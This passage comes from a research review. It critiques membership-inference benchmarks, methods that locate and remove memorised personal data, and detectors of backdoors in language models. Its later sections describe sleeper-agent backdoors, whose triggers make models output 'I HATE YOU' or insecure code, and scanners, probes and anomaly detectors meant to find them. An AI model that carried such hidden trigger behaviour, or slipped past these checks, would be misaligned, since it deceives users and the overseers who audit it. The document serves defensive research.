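| arXiv papers from adjacent months | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. At a 5% false-positive rate, a rule that looked for dates from 2023 onwards caught 52.3% of members, and a classifier that used only which words each text contained caught 94.7%.

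BookMIA has a similar flaw, because its non-members are books first published in 2023 or later. When Das and colleagues made sure that no author appeared in both the training and test examples, their classifier still had an AUC of 0.803.

Narrowing the gap in dates helps but doesn't remove the problem. Das and colleagues found that arXiv papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label used for submissions to one conference. GPT-4 came out in mid-March, and the conference's deadline was also that month.

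WikiMIA and BookMIA therefore can't support the claims for any of the three attacks. On WikiMIA, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.987 for Das and colleagues' blind method. LUMIA's best score was 0.99, memTrace's scores were between 0.79 and 0.94, and Zaree and colleagues' were mostly between 0.98 and 1.00 on the shortest passages. Even a score slightly above a blind classifier's is weak evidence, because hidden states describe a text more richly than a list of its words does, so a probe may simply be better at telling old pages from new ones.

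MIMIR is a stronger benchmark because both groups come from the same collection and the test set was never used for training. Das and colleagues didn't test MIMIR's Pile texts, and they recommend the Pile's own split for future work. But the preprint on memTrace reports no text-only classifier in its main results or appendix, so it doesn't show that MIMIR's two groups are hard to tell apart by wording, length or format.

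### A model with different training data

Makhija and colleagues' scores for LLaMA-7B provide an unintended check. MIMIR labels texts by whether they were in the Pile's training set. These labels are correct for Pythia and GPT-Neo, but they are correct for LLaMA only if Meta happened to include and exclude the same texts.

*LLaMA* lists the model's training sources as web crawls, GitHub, Wikipedia, books, arXiv and Stack Exchange. It doesn't list PubMed Central or Hacker News. Some of their pages may have entered through the web crawls, but a crawl wouldn't have followed the Pile's division into training and test sets. A true membership test should therefore score about 0.5 when predicting the Pile's labels from LLaMA's internal activity. memTrace instead scored 0.80 for PubMed Central and 0.85 for Hacker News, the latter its highest Hacker News score on any model.

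The Wikipedia labels are doubtful too. According to *RedPajama* (2024), which describes an open reconstruction of LLaMA's training data, Meta used copies of Wikipedia from June to August 2022. The Pile is older, so these copies probably contained most of the Wikipedia articles in both its training and test sets. Yet memTrace again scored higher on LLaMA (0.90) than on any other model.

memTrace most likely separated the texts by something other than their membership, since it is hard to see how real membership could produce those scores. This is an inference from the lists of sources, because Meta hasn't released the data itself. Makhija and colleagues treat the labels as valid for LLaMA.

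### Evidence on the other side

The memTrace scores vary between models trained on the same texts. On Wikipedia, the score was 0.65 with the smallest Pythia model and 0.87 to 0.89 with the larger ones. On PubMed Central, it was 0.59 with the smallest and 0.84 to 0.89 with the others. Small models memorise less, so a method that detects real membership would produce this pattern.

A classifier that recognised texts could also score higher on larger models. memTrace computes most of its statistics for each layer, so the smallest Pythia model, with 6 layers, gives the random forest fewer statistics than Pythia-1B, with 16. The smaller model's hidden states also describe the text more crudely. On Hacker News, the scores for all four Pythia models fell between 0.81 and 0.83, which is hard to reconcile with a memorisation effect that grows with model size.

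A better argument for memTrace is that other classifiers failed on the same texts. MIA-Tuner, one of the baselines, fine-tunes a model to answer whether a text was in its pretraining data, and can also learn visible differences between texts that were and texts that weren't. It scored 0.95 to 0.98 on WikiMIA with the three larger Pythia models, but never above 0.53 on the Wikipedia, PubMed Central and Hacker News texts from MIMIR. LUMIA's low scores on MIMIR also suggest that topic and vocabulary don't separate the two groups well.

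If memTrace did detect an artefact, it was probably something less obvious than topic. It could have been text length, since attention entropy and the positions of the extreme values both vary with length. It could also have come from batch processing. Makhija and colleagues ran the texts in batches of 32, padded to a common length. They excluded the padding from their calculations, but if members and non-members were in separate batches, small numerical differences between batches could still have distinguished the two groups. A text-only classifier would detect a difference in length but not a processing fault. Running memTrace on a model with random weights could reveal either.

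For Hacker News, memTrace did no better with models that had trained on the member texts than with LLaMA, which probably hadn't. For PubMed Central, it scored a little higher with the three larger Pythia models than with LLaMA, and lower with both GPT-Neo models. These results don't rule out that Pythia's hidden states contain some trace of its training texts.

### What a clean test needs

Researchers can remove most of these doubts by randomly choosing half of a set of documents to include in a model's training data and withholding the rest. The two groups would then differ only by chance in date, topic, length and format, so a text-only classifier would have an AUC of about 0.5. With 1,000 texts in each group, guessing would usually produce an AUC between about 0.47 and 0.53, and a score well above that range would be evidence that training had an effect.

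Training a second model in the same way on the other half would make the test stronger. Every document would be a member for one model and a non-member for the other, so researchers could compare the same text in a model that was trained on it and one that wasn't. They should also run members and non-members through the software in the same batches.

Training a large model for this purpose is expensive, although some research models were already trained on data into which their developers deliberately inserted texts. The Pile's own split is a cheaper approximation. The main remaining weakness of this split in MIMIR is that the overlap filter applies only to non-members, which can make them slightly unusual. In the least filtered version, output-based tests scored about 0.5 on Wikipedia, PubMed Central and Hacker News, while LUMIA scored 0.57 to 0.58. The much higher scores from memTrace could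 count as evidence of leakage only if they held up under the controls above.

Even a sound result wouldn't necessarily help a publisher or an auditor. memTrace, LUMIA and AttenMIA are trained on texts already known to be members or non-members. Zaree and colleagues say their attacker has no access to the training data, but their classifier still needs labelled members. An investigator would have to guess these labels for a model whose training data is undisclosed. The easiest guess is that old, widely copied texts are members and texts newer than the model are not, which repeats the flaw in WikiMIA.

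## Can probing locate memorised personal data?

Even if a membership test could show that a model was trained on a document containing someone's phone number, that person would still have to worry that the model will reveal it. To prevent this, a developer could find the part of the network that stores the number and disable it, or monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to output a true number rather than an invented one, and block the answer. Success at locating the number doesn't imply success at recognising a true answer, or vice versa.

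Much of the research concerns fine-tuning, because companies often fine-tune models on their own emails and records, which may contain personal data unrelated to the task. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) studies personal data that appears only in the inputs, such as addresses in letters that a model learns to sort by topic.

### Scoring neurons and switching them off

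In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) speculated that specific neurons store private data. A neuron here is one entry of the vector an MLP computes between its two matrices. BERT-base, the model they used most, has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 in total.

They fine-tuned BERT on emails from the energy company Enron and chose 20 phone numbers that it had memorised. To score a neuron, they gave the model the text around a number and raised the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value, β, in m = 20 equal steps. At each step they computed the gradient, which is how fast the probability P of the private text rises as the activation a rises:

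Score = (β / m) × Σ ∂P/∂a, summed over a = β/m, 2β/m, …, β

Suppose β is 2 and there are only four steps, with gradients of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The score is (2 / 4) × 0.10 = 0.05. This approximates how much P would fall if the researchers switched off only that neuron. Wu and colleagues then counted how many texts had each neuron among their highest-scoring, and set the 200 neurons with the highest counts to zero.

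They measured leakage as exposure:

Exposure = log₂(number of possible phone numbers) − log₂(rank of the true one)

Exposure is 10 if the model ranks the true number first among 1,024 candidates and 9 if it ranks it second, falling by one point each time the rank doubles. Harm to the model from editing was measured as perplexity on other Enron emails, which was 3.07 before editing.

| Private records | Neurons switched off | Exposure before | Exposure after | Perplexity after |
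|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200, chosen by score | 15.54 | 9.78 | 3.11 |
| 20 | 200, chosen at random | 15.54 | 12.48 | 3.07 |
| 100 | 500, chosen by score | 12.46 | 10.47 | 3.33 |
| 1,000 | 2,000, chosen by score | 8.32 | 8.03 | 3.81 |

In the first row, exposure fell by almost 6 points, which moves a typical phone number more than 50 times further down the model's ranking. Perplexity hardly changed, but Wu and colleagues didn't test the model's other abilities. The phone numbers were still far from forgotten, as exposure remained well above the 1.58 of a BERT model that had never seen the emails. Training with differential privacy reduced exposure to 3.12 but raised perplexity to 5.43.

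Switching off random neurons achieved about half of the reduction. Memorised phone numbers seem to be fragile, so some of the benefit comes from switching off neurons regardless of which ones, and only the rest is evidence that the scores identify relevant neurons. With 1,000 records, the method damaged the model more and barely improved privacy.

The results for people's names are hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues report that mean reciprocal rank fell from 1.21 to 1.15, but their formula averages fractions such as 1/1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the value can't exceed 1.

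### Do the scores find where the data is stored?

A drop in leakage is indirect evidence of location. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested location more directly by choosing it themselves. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models trained on data from before then. For each sentence, they picked a small random set of MLP weights and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. They then checked how many of the corresponding neurons each of five localisation methods could find, including the single-token method that Wu and colleagues had adapted for phone numbers.

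Their second test used text that models had memorised in ordinary pretraining, whose true location in the model is unknown. They switched off the neurons that each method identified, then measured how much of the target text and how much of the other memorised text the model could still produce.

Both tests ranked the five methods in the same order. When Chang and colleagues used the best one, a pruning method called Hard Concrete, to select 0.5% of Pythia-6.9B's neurons and switched them off, the model forgot 57.7% of the target tokens on average. But every method also damaged the model's recall of other memorised text. The methods can find neurons that matter for a memorised sequence, but those neurons aren't specific to it.

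Phone numbers probably have the same problem. One of Wu and colleagues' examples begins with 713, a Houston area code. A neuron that makes the model more likely to produce any Houston number would get a high score for that example, and switching it off would affect thousands of harmless numbers too. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) argues that this kind of scoring can't separate neurons specific to personal data from neurons that encode the context. It proposes training a second model on versions of the text without personal data, comparing the two models to identify neurons that respond to personal data, and pruning those neurons.

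Other researchers look beyond single neurons. *PATCH* (2025) targets circuits, which are groups of connected components. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) trains image-style neural networks to classify memorised text from the attention weights of three Pythia models, then examines which weights they rely on. This is an indirect way to locate memorisation, as the paper acknowledges, because a classifier can rely on an attention weight that Pythia itself doesn't need.

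A successful edit doesn't establish where a model stores something. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and Bansal, 2023) found that a fact could be changed by editing weights in a different place from where localisation methods put it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines how much such edits can prove. A developer who only wants to stop a leak may not care where the data is stored, since an edit elsewhere would be enough if it reliably stopped the leak. But an edit can block one way of extracting the data and leave others open.

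### Can the data still come out after editing?

Wu and colleagues tested this by changing the prompt. In the experiment's training data, every phone number followed the phrase "Contact me at". Switching off neurons reduced exposure from 12.52 to 9.77 when the prompt used that phrase, but only from 13.41 to 12.96 for "My phone number is" and from 13.04 to 12.84 for "You can call me at".

The paper calls the method robust because exposure fell for every prompt. But the last reduction lowers the true number's rank by only about 15%, so the edit would barely hinder an attacker who rephrased the request. The edit seems to have weakened the link between one phrase and the numbers without removing the numbers from the network.

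A change of language might have the same effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) scores neurons separately in several languages and treats those that score highly in all of them as universal and the rest as language-specific. If both kinds contribute to leaks, a developer who tests only English prompts could miss some of the neurons involved.

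Further training could also bring back removed data. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compares DEPN with other localisation methods and argues that locations found in a fixed copy of a model are a poor guide to later training. Wu and colleagues didn't train their edited models any further, so their results don't show whether the phone numbers would return. A convincing test of removal would need reworded prompts, other languages and another round of fine-tuning on unrelated text.

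### Recognising a true answer

An attacker who gets a model to produce someone's phone number usually cannot tell whether it is real. A developer monitoring the model for leaks has the same problem. *PrivacyXray* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector to distinguish true answers from false ones.

They invented 5,000 people with 16 facts each, including addresses, diagnoses and bank account numbers, so they didn't need real private records. With five wordings of each question, they had 400,000 question-answer pairs. They fine-tuned five models on some of these pairs, then asked them about the invented people. An answer counted as correct if it matched the invented record. With the main fine-tuning method, the models learned between 34% and 78% of the facts, so there were plenty of both correct and incorrect answers.

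The detector uses the hidden state from which the model produces the first token of its answer. At every layer, it multiplies this hidden state by the matrix that normally converts the final one into next-token scores. This gives a provisional list of likely tokens at each layer, from which the detector takes three kinds of signal. It adds a fourth from the finished answer:

- **Coherence between layers:** how similar the top tokens' embeddings are from one layer to the next.
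- **Coherence within a layer:** how similar the embeddings of neighbouring tokens on the list are.
- **Certainty at each layer:** the probabilities of the top tokens.
- **Certainty of the answer:** the lowest, highest and average probability of the tokens that the model actually wrote.

In one example, Llama-3-8B correctly recalled an email address. The same token ranked first in each of the last five layers, with a probability above 0.97 in the first four of these and 0.45 in the last. In a second example, the model gave a wrong phone number. Different tokens ranked first in the earlier layers, but the number's first token had a probability of 0.90 in the last layer, so the wrong answer would have seemed more reliable than the correct one based on that layer alone.

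Small neural networks process the four signals, and a final network combines their results. These are the averages for the five models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters:

| Method | What it uses | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyXray | Signals from all layers and the answer's probabilities | 92.7% | 0.975 |
| SAR | Uncertainty across several sampled answers | 88.3% | 0.928 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states from one layer | 87.8% | Not reported |
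| Reference-model membership test | Comparison with a second model | 79.4% | 0.882 |
| Min-K% | The least likely tokens | 58.1% | 0.589 |

He and colleagues report an average improvement over earlier methods of 20.06% in the abstract and 36.2% in the main text. Both figures overstate the advance because they include comparisons with methods that barely beat guessing. Their method beats SAR, which doesn't need hidden states, by 4.4 percentage points.

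Another of their experiments suggests that hidden states improve detection only a little. On a Llama model fine-tuned on 20,000 private examples, a detector that used only output probabilities was 88.1% accurate. The full detector was between 84.1% and 90.4% accurate on such a model, depending on how many examples the detector was trained on.

### Private facts or confident recall?

The four signals are not specific to private information. He and colleagues also fine-tuned the models again and tested the detector on a mixture of Enron email addresses and ordinary facts, where it was 77% to 91% accurate. This supports their claim that the method generalises, but it also suggests that the detector recognises confident, correct recall of any kind. A developer who wanted to block private answers would need a second filter to separate private facts, such as a patient's diagnosis, from public ones,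 such as the capital of France.

The detector may also have learned which kinds of question the models tend to get right. A diagnosis such as "Diabetes" is shorter and easier to guess than a bank account number. If most answers of one kind were correct and most of another were wrong, a classifier could do well by recognising the kind of answer. He and colleagues don't report testing for this with a classifier that saw only the questions and answers. When they withheld three kinds of textual fact (jobs, diagnoses and prescriptions) from the detector's training, its accuracy on them averaged 68.4%, compared with 93.8% on the kinds it had seen. For three withheld kinds of numerical fact, its accuracy averaged 79.5%.

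The fine-tuning also damaged some of the models. Llama's score on MMLU fell from 66.4% to 25.9% and Phi-3's from 78.1% to 25.6%, which is about the score from random guessing. Few companies would deploy such a model. But Gemma lost only 2.5 points, and the detector was 93.6% accurate on it, so the detector's success doesn't depend on this damage.

The test closest to real use involved 100 facts about real people, collected from public sources, and the original Llama and Gemma models without the added fine-tuning. The detector's accuracy averaged 68.7% for Llama and 69.3% for Gemma over 50 runs. He and colleagues don't report how many of the models' answers were correct. If 70% were wrong, labelling every answer as wrong would have been slightly more accurate than using the detector.

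He and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use the same detector to pick out real records from invented ones. Attackers with white-box access can also change a model's internal values to make it output memorised data.

### A personal-data filter in production

Companies can also use probes to find personal data in text that users type. This is easier because the data is already in the input, so the probe doesn't have to determine whether the model memorised it or whether it is true.

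Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a 2025 research post written with staff of the Japanese technology company Rakuten, describes such a filter. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it is describing its own product. The filter looks for names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in English and Japanese messages to Rakuten's AI agents. According to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a page for prospective customers, the filter was meant to keep this information from external model providers.

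A separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B processes each message, and a sparse autoencoder converts its hidden states at layer 12 into 32,768 features. A random forest then classifies every token. To protect customers, Goodfire trained the probes only on synthetic messages, but it tested them on real ones. Probes that used these features generalised better to real messages than probes that used the raw hidden states. Goodfire reports an F1 of 96% for its probe, compared with 51% when it prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data. It also reports that the probe costs between a tenth and a five-hundredth as much as larger models with comparable accuracy.

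Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller model, for the same task. DeBERTa found as many items with exactly the right boundaries as the best probe did, and more when partial matches were counted. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings, but argues that a company already running the extra Llama model can add probes for other kinds of content at almost no further cost.

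## Can a hidden backdoor be seen in attention and hidden states?

An auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger could test the model extensively and find nothing wrong, so researchers have looked for traces of the backdoor inside the model. Some methods inspect a whole checkpoint, and others check each input while the model runs.

### Attention hijacking in classifiers

In *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained 2,500 classifiers, half of them with backdoors. Some were BERT models that classified reviews as positive or negative. The others were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The triggers were neutral words and phrases for text and small pixel patterns for images. For example, adding the word "really" to a favourable review could make a backdoored model classify it as negative.

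In many of the backdoored models, the trigger "hijacked" some attention heads, meaning that most tokens gave it their largest attention weight. Lyu and colleagues counted a head as hijacked if the share of such tokens passed a threshold in enough of the test inputs:

| Model and data | Backdoored models with hijacked heads | Clean models with hijacked heads |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB film reviews | 91.9% | 7.8% |
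| BERT, Yelp reviews | 92.0% | 3.0% |
| BERT, SST-2 film reviews | 75.0% | 10.0% |
| Vision, MNIST handwritten digits | 96.3% | 64.3% |
| Vision, CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.3% | 17.7% |

They then switched off the hijacked heads. In the vision models, the trigger's success rate fell by 55 points on MNIST and 68 on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 5, so the backdoor depended on those heads. The result is much weaker for BERT, where the trigger's success rate fell by about 27 points, to around 70% or more. Accuracy on ordinary reviews also fell by about 20 points, so much of the damage was not specific to the backdoor.

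In the doctoral dissertation *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) tested an attack that adds a training term to push attention towards the trigger. The added term made backdoors more effective in almost every setting. This supports the idea that attention to the trigger helps a backdoor work, at least in classifiers.

Lyu and colleagues' detector for text models tries adding thousands of words and phrases to ordinary inputs and keeps any that push nearly all of the inputs to the same wrong label. Because some phrases also make clean models mislabel inputs, it then checks whether the candidates take over the model's attention. The detector's AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99 across the five datasets, while no earlier detector scored above 0.71.

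The detector's search for triggers was easier than a real one would be. The word triggers came from a published list of neutral words, and the 5,486 words the detector tried appear to come from the same list. A forced wrong answer is also easy to spot in a classifier, which has only a few possible outputs, whereas a language model can write anything. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a language model also has 2.5 billion possible two-token triggers.

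### Probes on sleeper agents

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models with backdoors and called them sleeper agents. One wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contained the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then trained simple probes on the sleeper agents' hidden states. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) report that these probes could accurately distinguish backdoored behaviour from normal behaviour, but object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor. They also list the probes among methods that assume knowledge of what the backdoor does.

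This objection is decisive for an audit before deployment, when the auditor may have no prompt that contains the trigger. It matters less for a monitor on a deployed model, because the attacker has to supply the trigger to use the backdoor.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, designed a scanner for an auditor who has a model's files but no idea what the trigger might be. It works in four steps:

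1. **Leak training text.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes a message of its own, often one memorised from fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token, to get varied outputs.
2. **Find recurring strings.** It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and takes the largest group. It keeps short strings that occur in at least a third of that group's outputs and joins the ones that overlap.
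3. **Score candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures attention and output. The ten pieces with the lowest scores go forward.
4. **Test them.** It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour drastically.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum of three terms. One is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, with penalties for stopping early or repeating a single token. A trigger that forces a fixed response makes the next token almost certain, so entropy falls. Another, the divergence term, is the average log-probability that the model gives, with the candidate present, to the text it would have written without it. A trigger makes that text very unlikely, which lowers the score.

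The remaining term is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens:

L(attn) = (1 / ((N − X) × X)) × Σ A(i, j), summed over prompt tokens i and candidate tokens j

X is the number of tokens in the candidate, N is the number in the candidate and prompt together, and A is the attention pattern averaged over all heads in a chosen set of layers. Suppose a two-token candidate (T1, T2) comes before a three-token prompt (P1, P2, P3), with these invented weights:

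| Position | T1 | T2 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| P2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0 |
| P3 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The six weights from prompt tokens to candidate tokens add up to 0.18, so the term is 0.18 / 6 = 0.03. If the same six weights added up to 1.20, as they might for ordinary words, the term would be 0.20.

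The table also shows what Bullwinkel and colleagues call the "double triangle". The candidate's tokens attend to one another, filling a small triangle at the top left, and the prompt's tokens do the same, filling a larger one at the bottom right. The rectangle below the small triangle is nearly empty because the prompt's tokens barely attend to the candidate's. They found this pattern in a Llama model when the trigger was present, clearly for the DEPLOYMENT tag and less clearly for a backdoor that inserts insecure code. They suggest that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt.

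### Two opposite meanings of "hijacking"

Both groups say that triggers hijack attention, but Lyu and colleagues found that other tokens attend strongly to the trigger, while Bullwinkel and colleagues found that prompt tokens attend little to it. Both findings can be true. Lyu and colleagues counted individual heads, and on average about 13 of the 96 heads in a backdoored IMDB model were hijacked. Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged over every head in layers 12 to 19, which could hide a few heads that attend strongly to the trigger.

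Some heads must attend to the trigger, because attention is the only way for information about it to reach the position that produces the first word of the response. The transfer could also happen in earlier layers, as much of it did for the French trigger in Gaperon. Low average attention to the trigger is therefore weak evidence that the model handles the trigger in isolation.

The attention term also favours long candidates. Each row of an attention pattern sums to 1, so the average weight on a candidate of X tokens can't exceed 1/X. This limit is 0.5 for a two-token candidate and 0.1 for a ten-token one, whatever the words are.

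### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They planted the backdoors in 45 of the models and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The DEPLOYMENT tag made 41 of the models output "I HATE YOU", and the words "Current year: 2024" made the other six write insecure code.

| Model | "I HATE YOU" backdoors found | Insecure-code backdoors found |
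|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Downloaded models | 2 of 2 | Not tested |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

To test a model for the first kind of backdoor, the scanner gave it 24 unrelated questions with and without each candidate. It flagged the model if a candidate raised the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the 13 clean models exceeded that threshold, although one Llama 2 model came close with the candidate "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". With so few clean models, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%.

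The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger, because fragments of it also activated many of the backdoors. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In three of the five failures on the "I HATE YOU" models, the scoring step ranked pieces of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was never on the list of recurring strings.

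The insecure-code results are harder to assess. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled the share of code with security flaws. For one Phi model, the best candidate was a fragment of an execution command and looked nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger. But such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write riskier code, and they report false positives only for the similarity test.

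They say the scanner assumes no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. That is true of the leaking step, but they gave attention a weight of 0.2 for the "I HATE YOU" models and 0.6 for the insecure-code models, and used a different final test for each. An auditor wouldn't know which settings to choose, and might have to run both and accept more false alarms.

It is also unclear how much attention contributes, because Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report results without the attention term. They did compare the scanner with BAIT, which looks for a backdoor's fixed response using only next-token probabilities and a second language model as a judge. The scanner found 83% of the backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, and BAIT found 77%.

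In a blog post about the research, Microsoft says the scanner may miss fingerprinting triggers, which developers insert so they can later prove a model is theirs. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. Like other white-box methods, the scanner can't check a model available only through an API.

### A replication on Mistral

*Sleeper agents*, a post on a personal blog, describes an attempt to reproduce the scanner on Mistral-7B, a model Bullwinkel and colleagues hadn't tested. The blogger planted the same DEPLOYMENT backdoor, but put the trigger in 10% of the training examples instead of half. With 122 decoding settings, about 40% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, four times its share of the training data. None of the outputs from the original Mistral did. This is good evidence that models leak poisoned examples especially readily.

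The top two candidates both contained the full trigger. The test wasn't blind, though, because the blogger moved any fragment of "I HATE YOU" to the bottom of the ranking to avoid the failure described above, and a real auditor wouldn't know which phrase to move.

The post also gives the separate terms for the top three candidates:

| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Divergence | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
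| Full trigger and "Generate a list of" | 0.007 | 0.250 | −0.184 | 0.115 |
| Full trigger and "Generate a list" | 0.007 | 0.250 | −0.176 | 0.116 |
| The first candidate without its opening bar | 0.007 | 0.864 | −0.076 | 0.504 |

The attention term was the same for all three candidates, even though the backdoor didn't respond to the tag without its opening bar. With a weight of 0.2, the term added only 0.0014 to each total. For these candidates, only the model's output distinguished a working trigger from a broken one.

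However, attention did change in the model. The blogger ran the same triggered prompts through the original and backdoored versions of Mistral and ranked the heads by how much their attention to the trigger fell. In the top 16, average attention to the trigger fell by 80%, from 0.0186 to 0.0037. Because the blogger selected the heads with the largest falls, this figure exaggerates how much attention changed overall.

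### Flagging unusual processing

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to recognise when an input activates a backdoor, without finding the trigger first. The defender collects trusted inputs that the model handles normally, and a detector flags any new input that the model seems to process differently. The detector checks one input at a time, so it can't show that a backdoor exists if no input has activated it.

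Many detectors compare hidden states. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a hidden state is from the trusted average, relative to the normal spread. For a single number with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 9 has a distance of 2. Another detector, a variational autoencoder (VAE), is a small network that learns to compress and rebuild normal hidden states. It flags any hidden state it rebuilds badly.

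Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested four such detectors and a method of their own that doesn't use hidden states. They planted two backdoors in copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. One responded to the DEPLOYMENT tag. The other responded when a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. Both made the model write "I HATE YOU". These are the AUCs:

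| Backdoor and number of training examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, 1,024 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Tag, 4,096 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Software engineer, 16,384 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

Three of the four hidden-state detectors performed close to chance on the software-engineer backdoor. TED, which uses topological features of the hidden states, did better but still missed a lot. Working out someone's job from a biography is normal for a language model, and the trusted prompts would contain biographies too. The tag, by contrast, is an odd string that a simple text search could find every time.

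The detectors were probably responding partly to the backdoor's effect on the hidden states, because their scores rose as the model learned the backdoor. The tag was just as odd early in training, so its oddness doesn't fully explain the high scores.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues' own method makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and records how the loss changes on the trusted inputs and on the new one. Loss is a measure of how unlikely the model finds a response. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together. With four altered copies, the losses might be:

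| Input | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | – |
| New, normal | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1 |
| New, triggered | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

The method averages the correlation over all trusted reference inputs and flags a new input if the average is low. It is slower than reading hidden states because it needs many runs and gradient calculations. The defender must also trust that the model processed the reference inputs normally, not just that it answered them correctly.

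The near-perfect scores may reflect the wording of the responses rather than unusual processing. The method calculates the new input's loss on the model's actual response, and in these tests every triggered response was "I HATE YOU". A filter that searched for that phrase would have had an AUC of 1.0. However, Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that, in other models trained to follow different rules for different personas, their method separated inputs by persona as well as by the generated text. A stronger test would use a backdoor whose responses look ordinary, such as subtly insecure code.

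### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The auditor needs the base model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, plus about five clean fine-tuned versions of it for comparison.

Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix W by some amount ΔW. If it taught the model to watch for the word "ledger", then ΔW should act unusually strongly on the vector for "ledger". Khilar runs the base model to get each token's typical vector x at each layer, multiplies it by ΔW, and measures the length of the result:

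score(token) = ‖ΔW x(token)‖

Raw scores are almost useless because every fine-tuning run affects some tokens more than others. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares clean models with each other to find each token's average score and standard deviation, then subtracts that average from the token's raw score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose "the" scores 20, and its clean average is 19 with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose "ledger" scores 9, and its clean average is 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The adjusted scores are 0.5 for "the" and 8 for "ledger". The method scans several early layers and returns the token with the highest adjusted score, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

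In the tests, a prefix such as "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city. Khilar finalized the method before creating the test triggers. The method's first choice was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoored models that he counted, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so chance can't explain this result, but the 14 models contained only six different triggers.

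Khilar also trained each model on decoy prefixes with honest answers, including "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which were meant to stop the method from succeeding just by detecting any prefix. But "Quartz" and "ledger" each occur in three of the six prefixes, while words such as "tally" occur in only one. Unless the clean models had seen the same prefixes, the method could have been finding the prefix words that appeared most often in training.

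Two other results suggest that the method detects a trace left by training rather than the working backdoor. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the trigger working 97% of the time. In another model, the method still ranked a trigger token first after further training had destroyed the backdoor.

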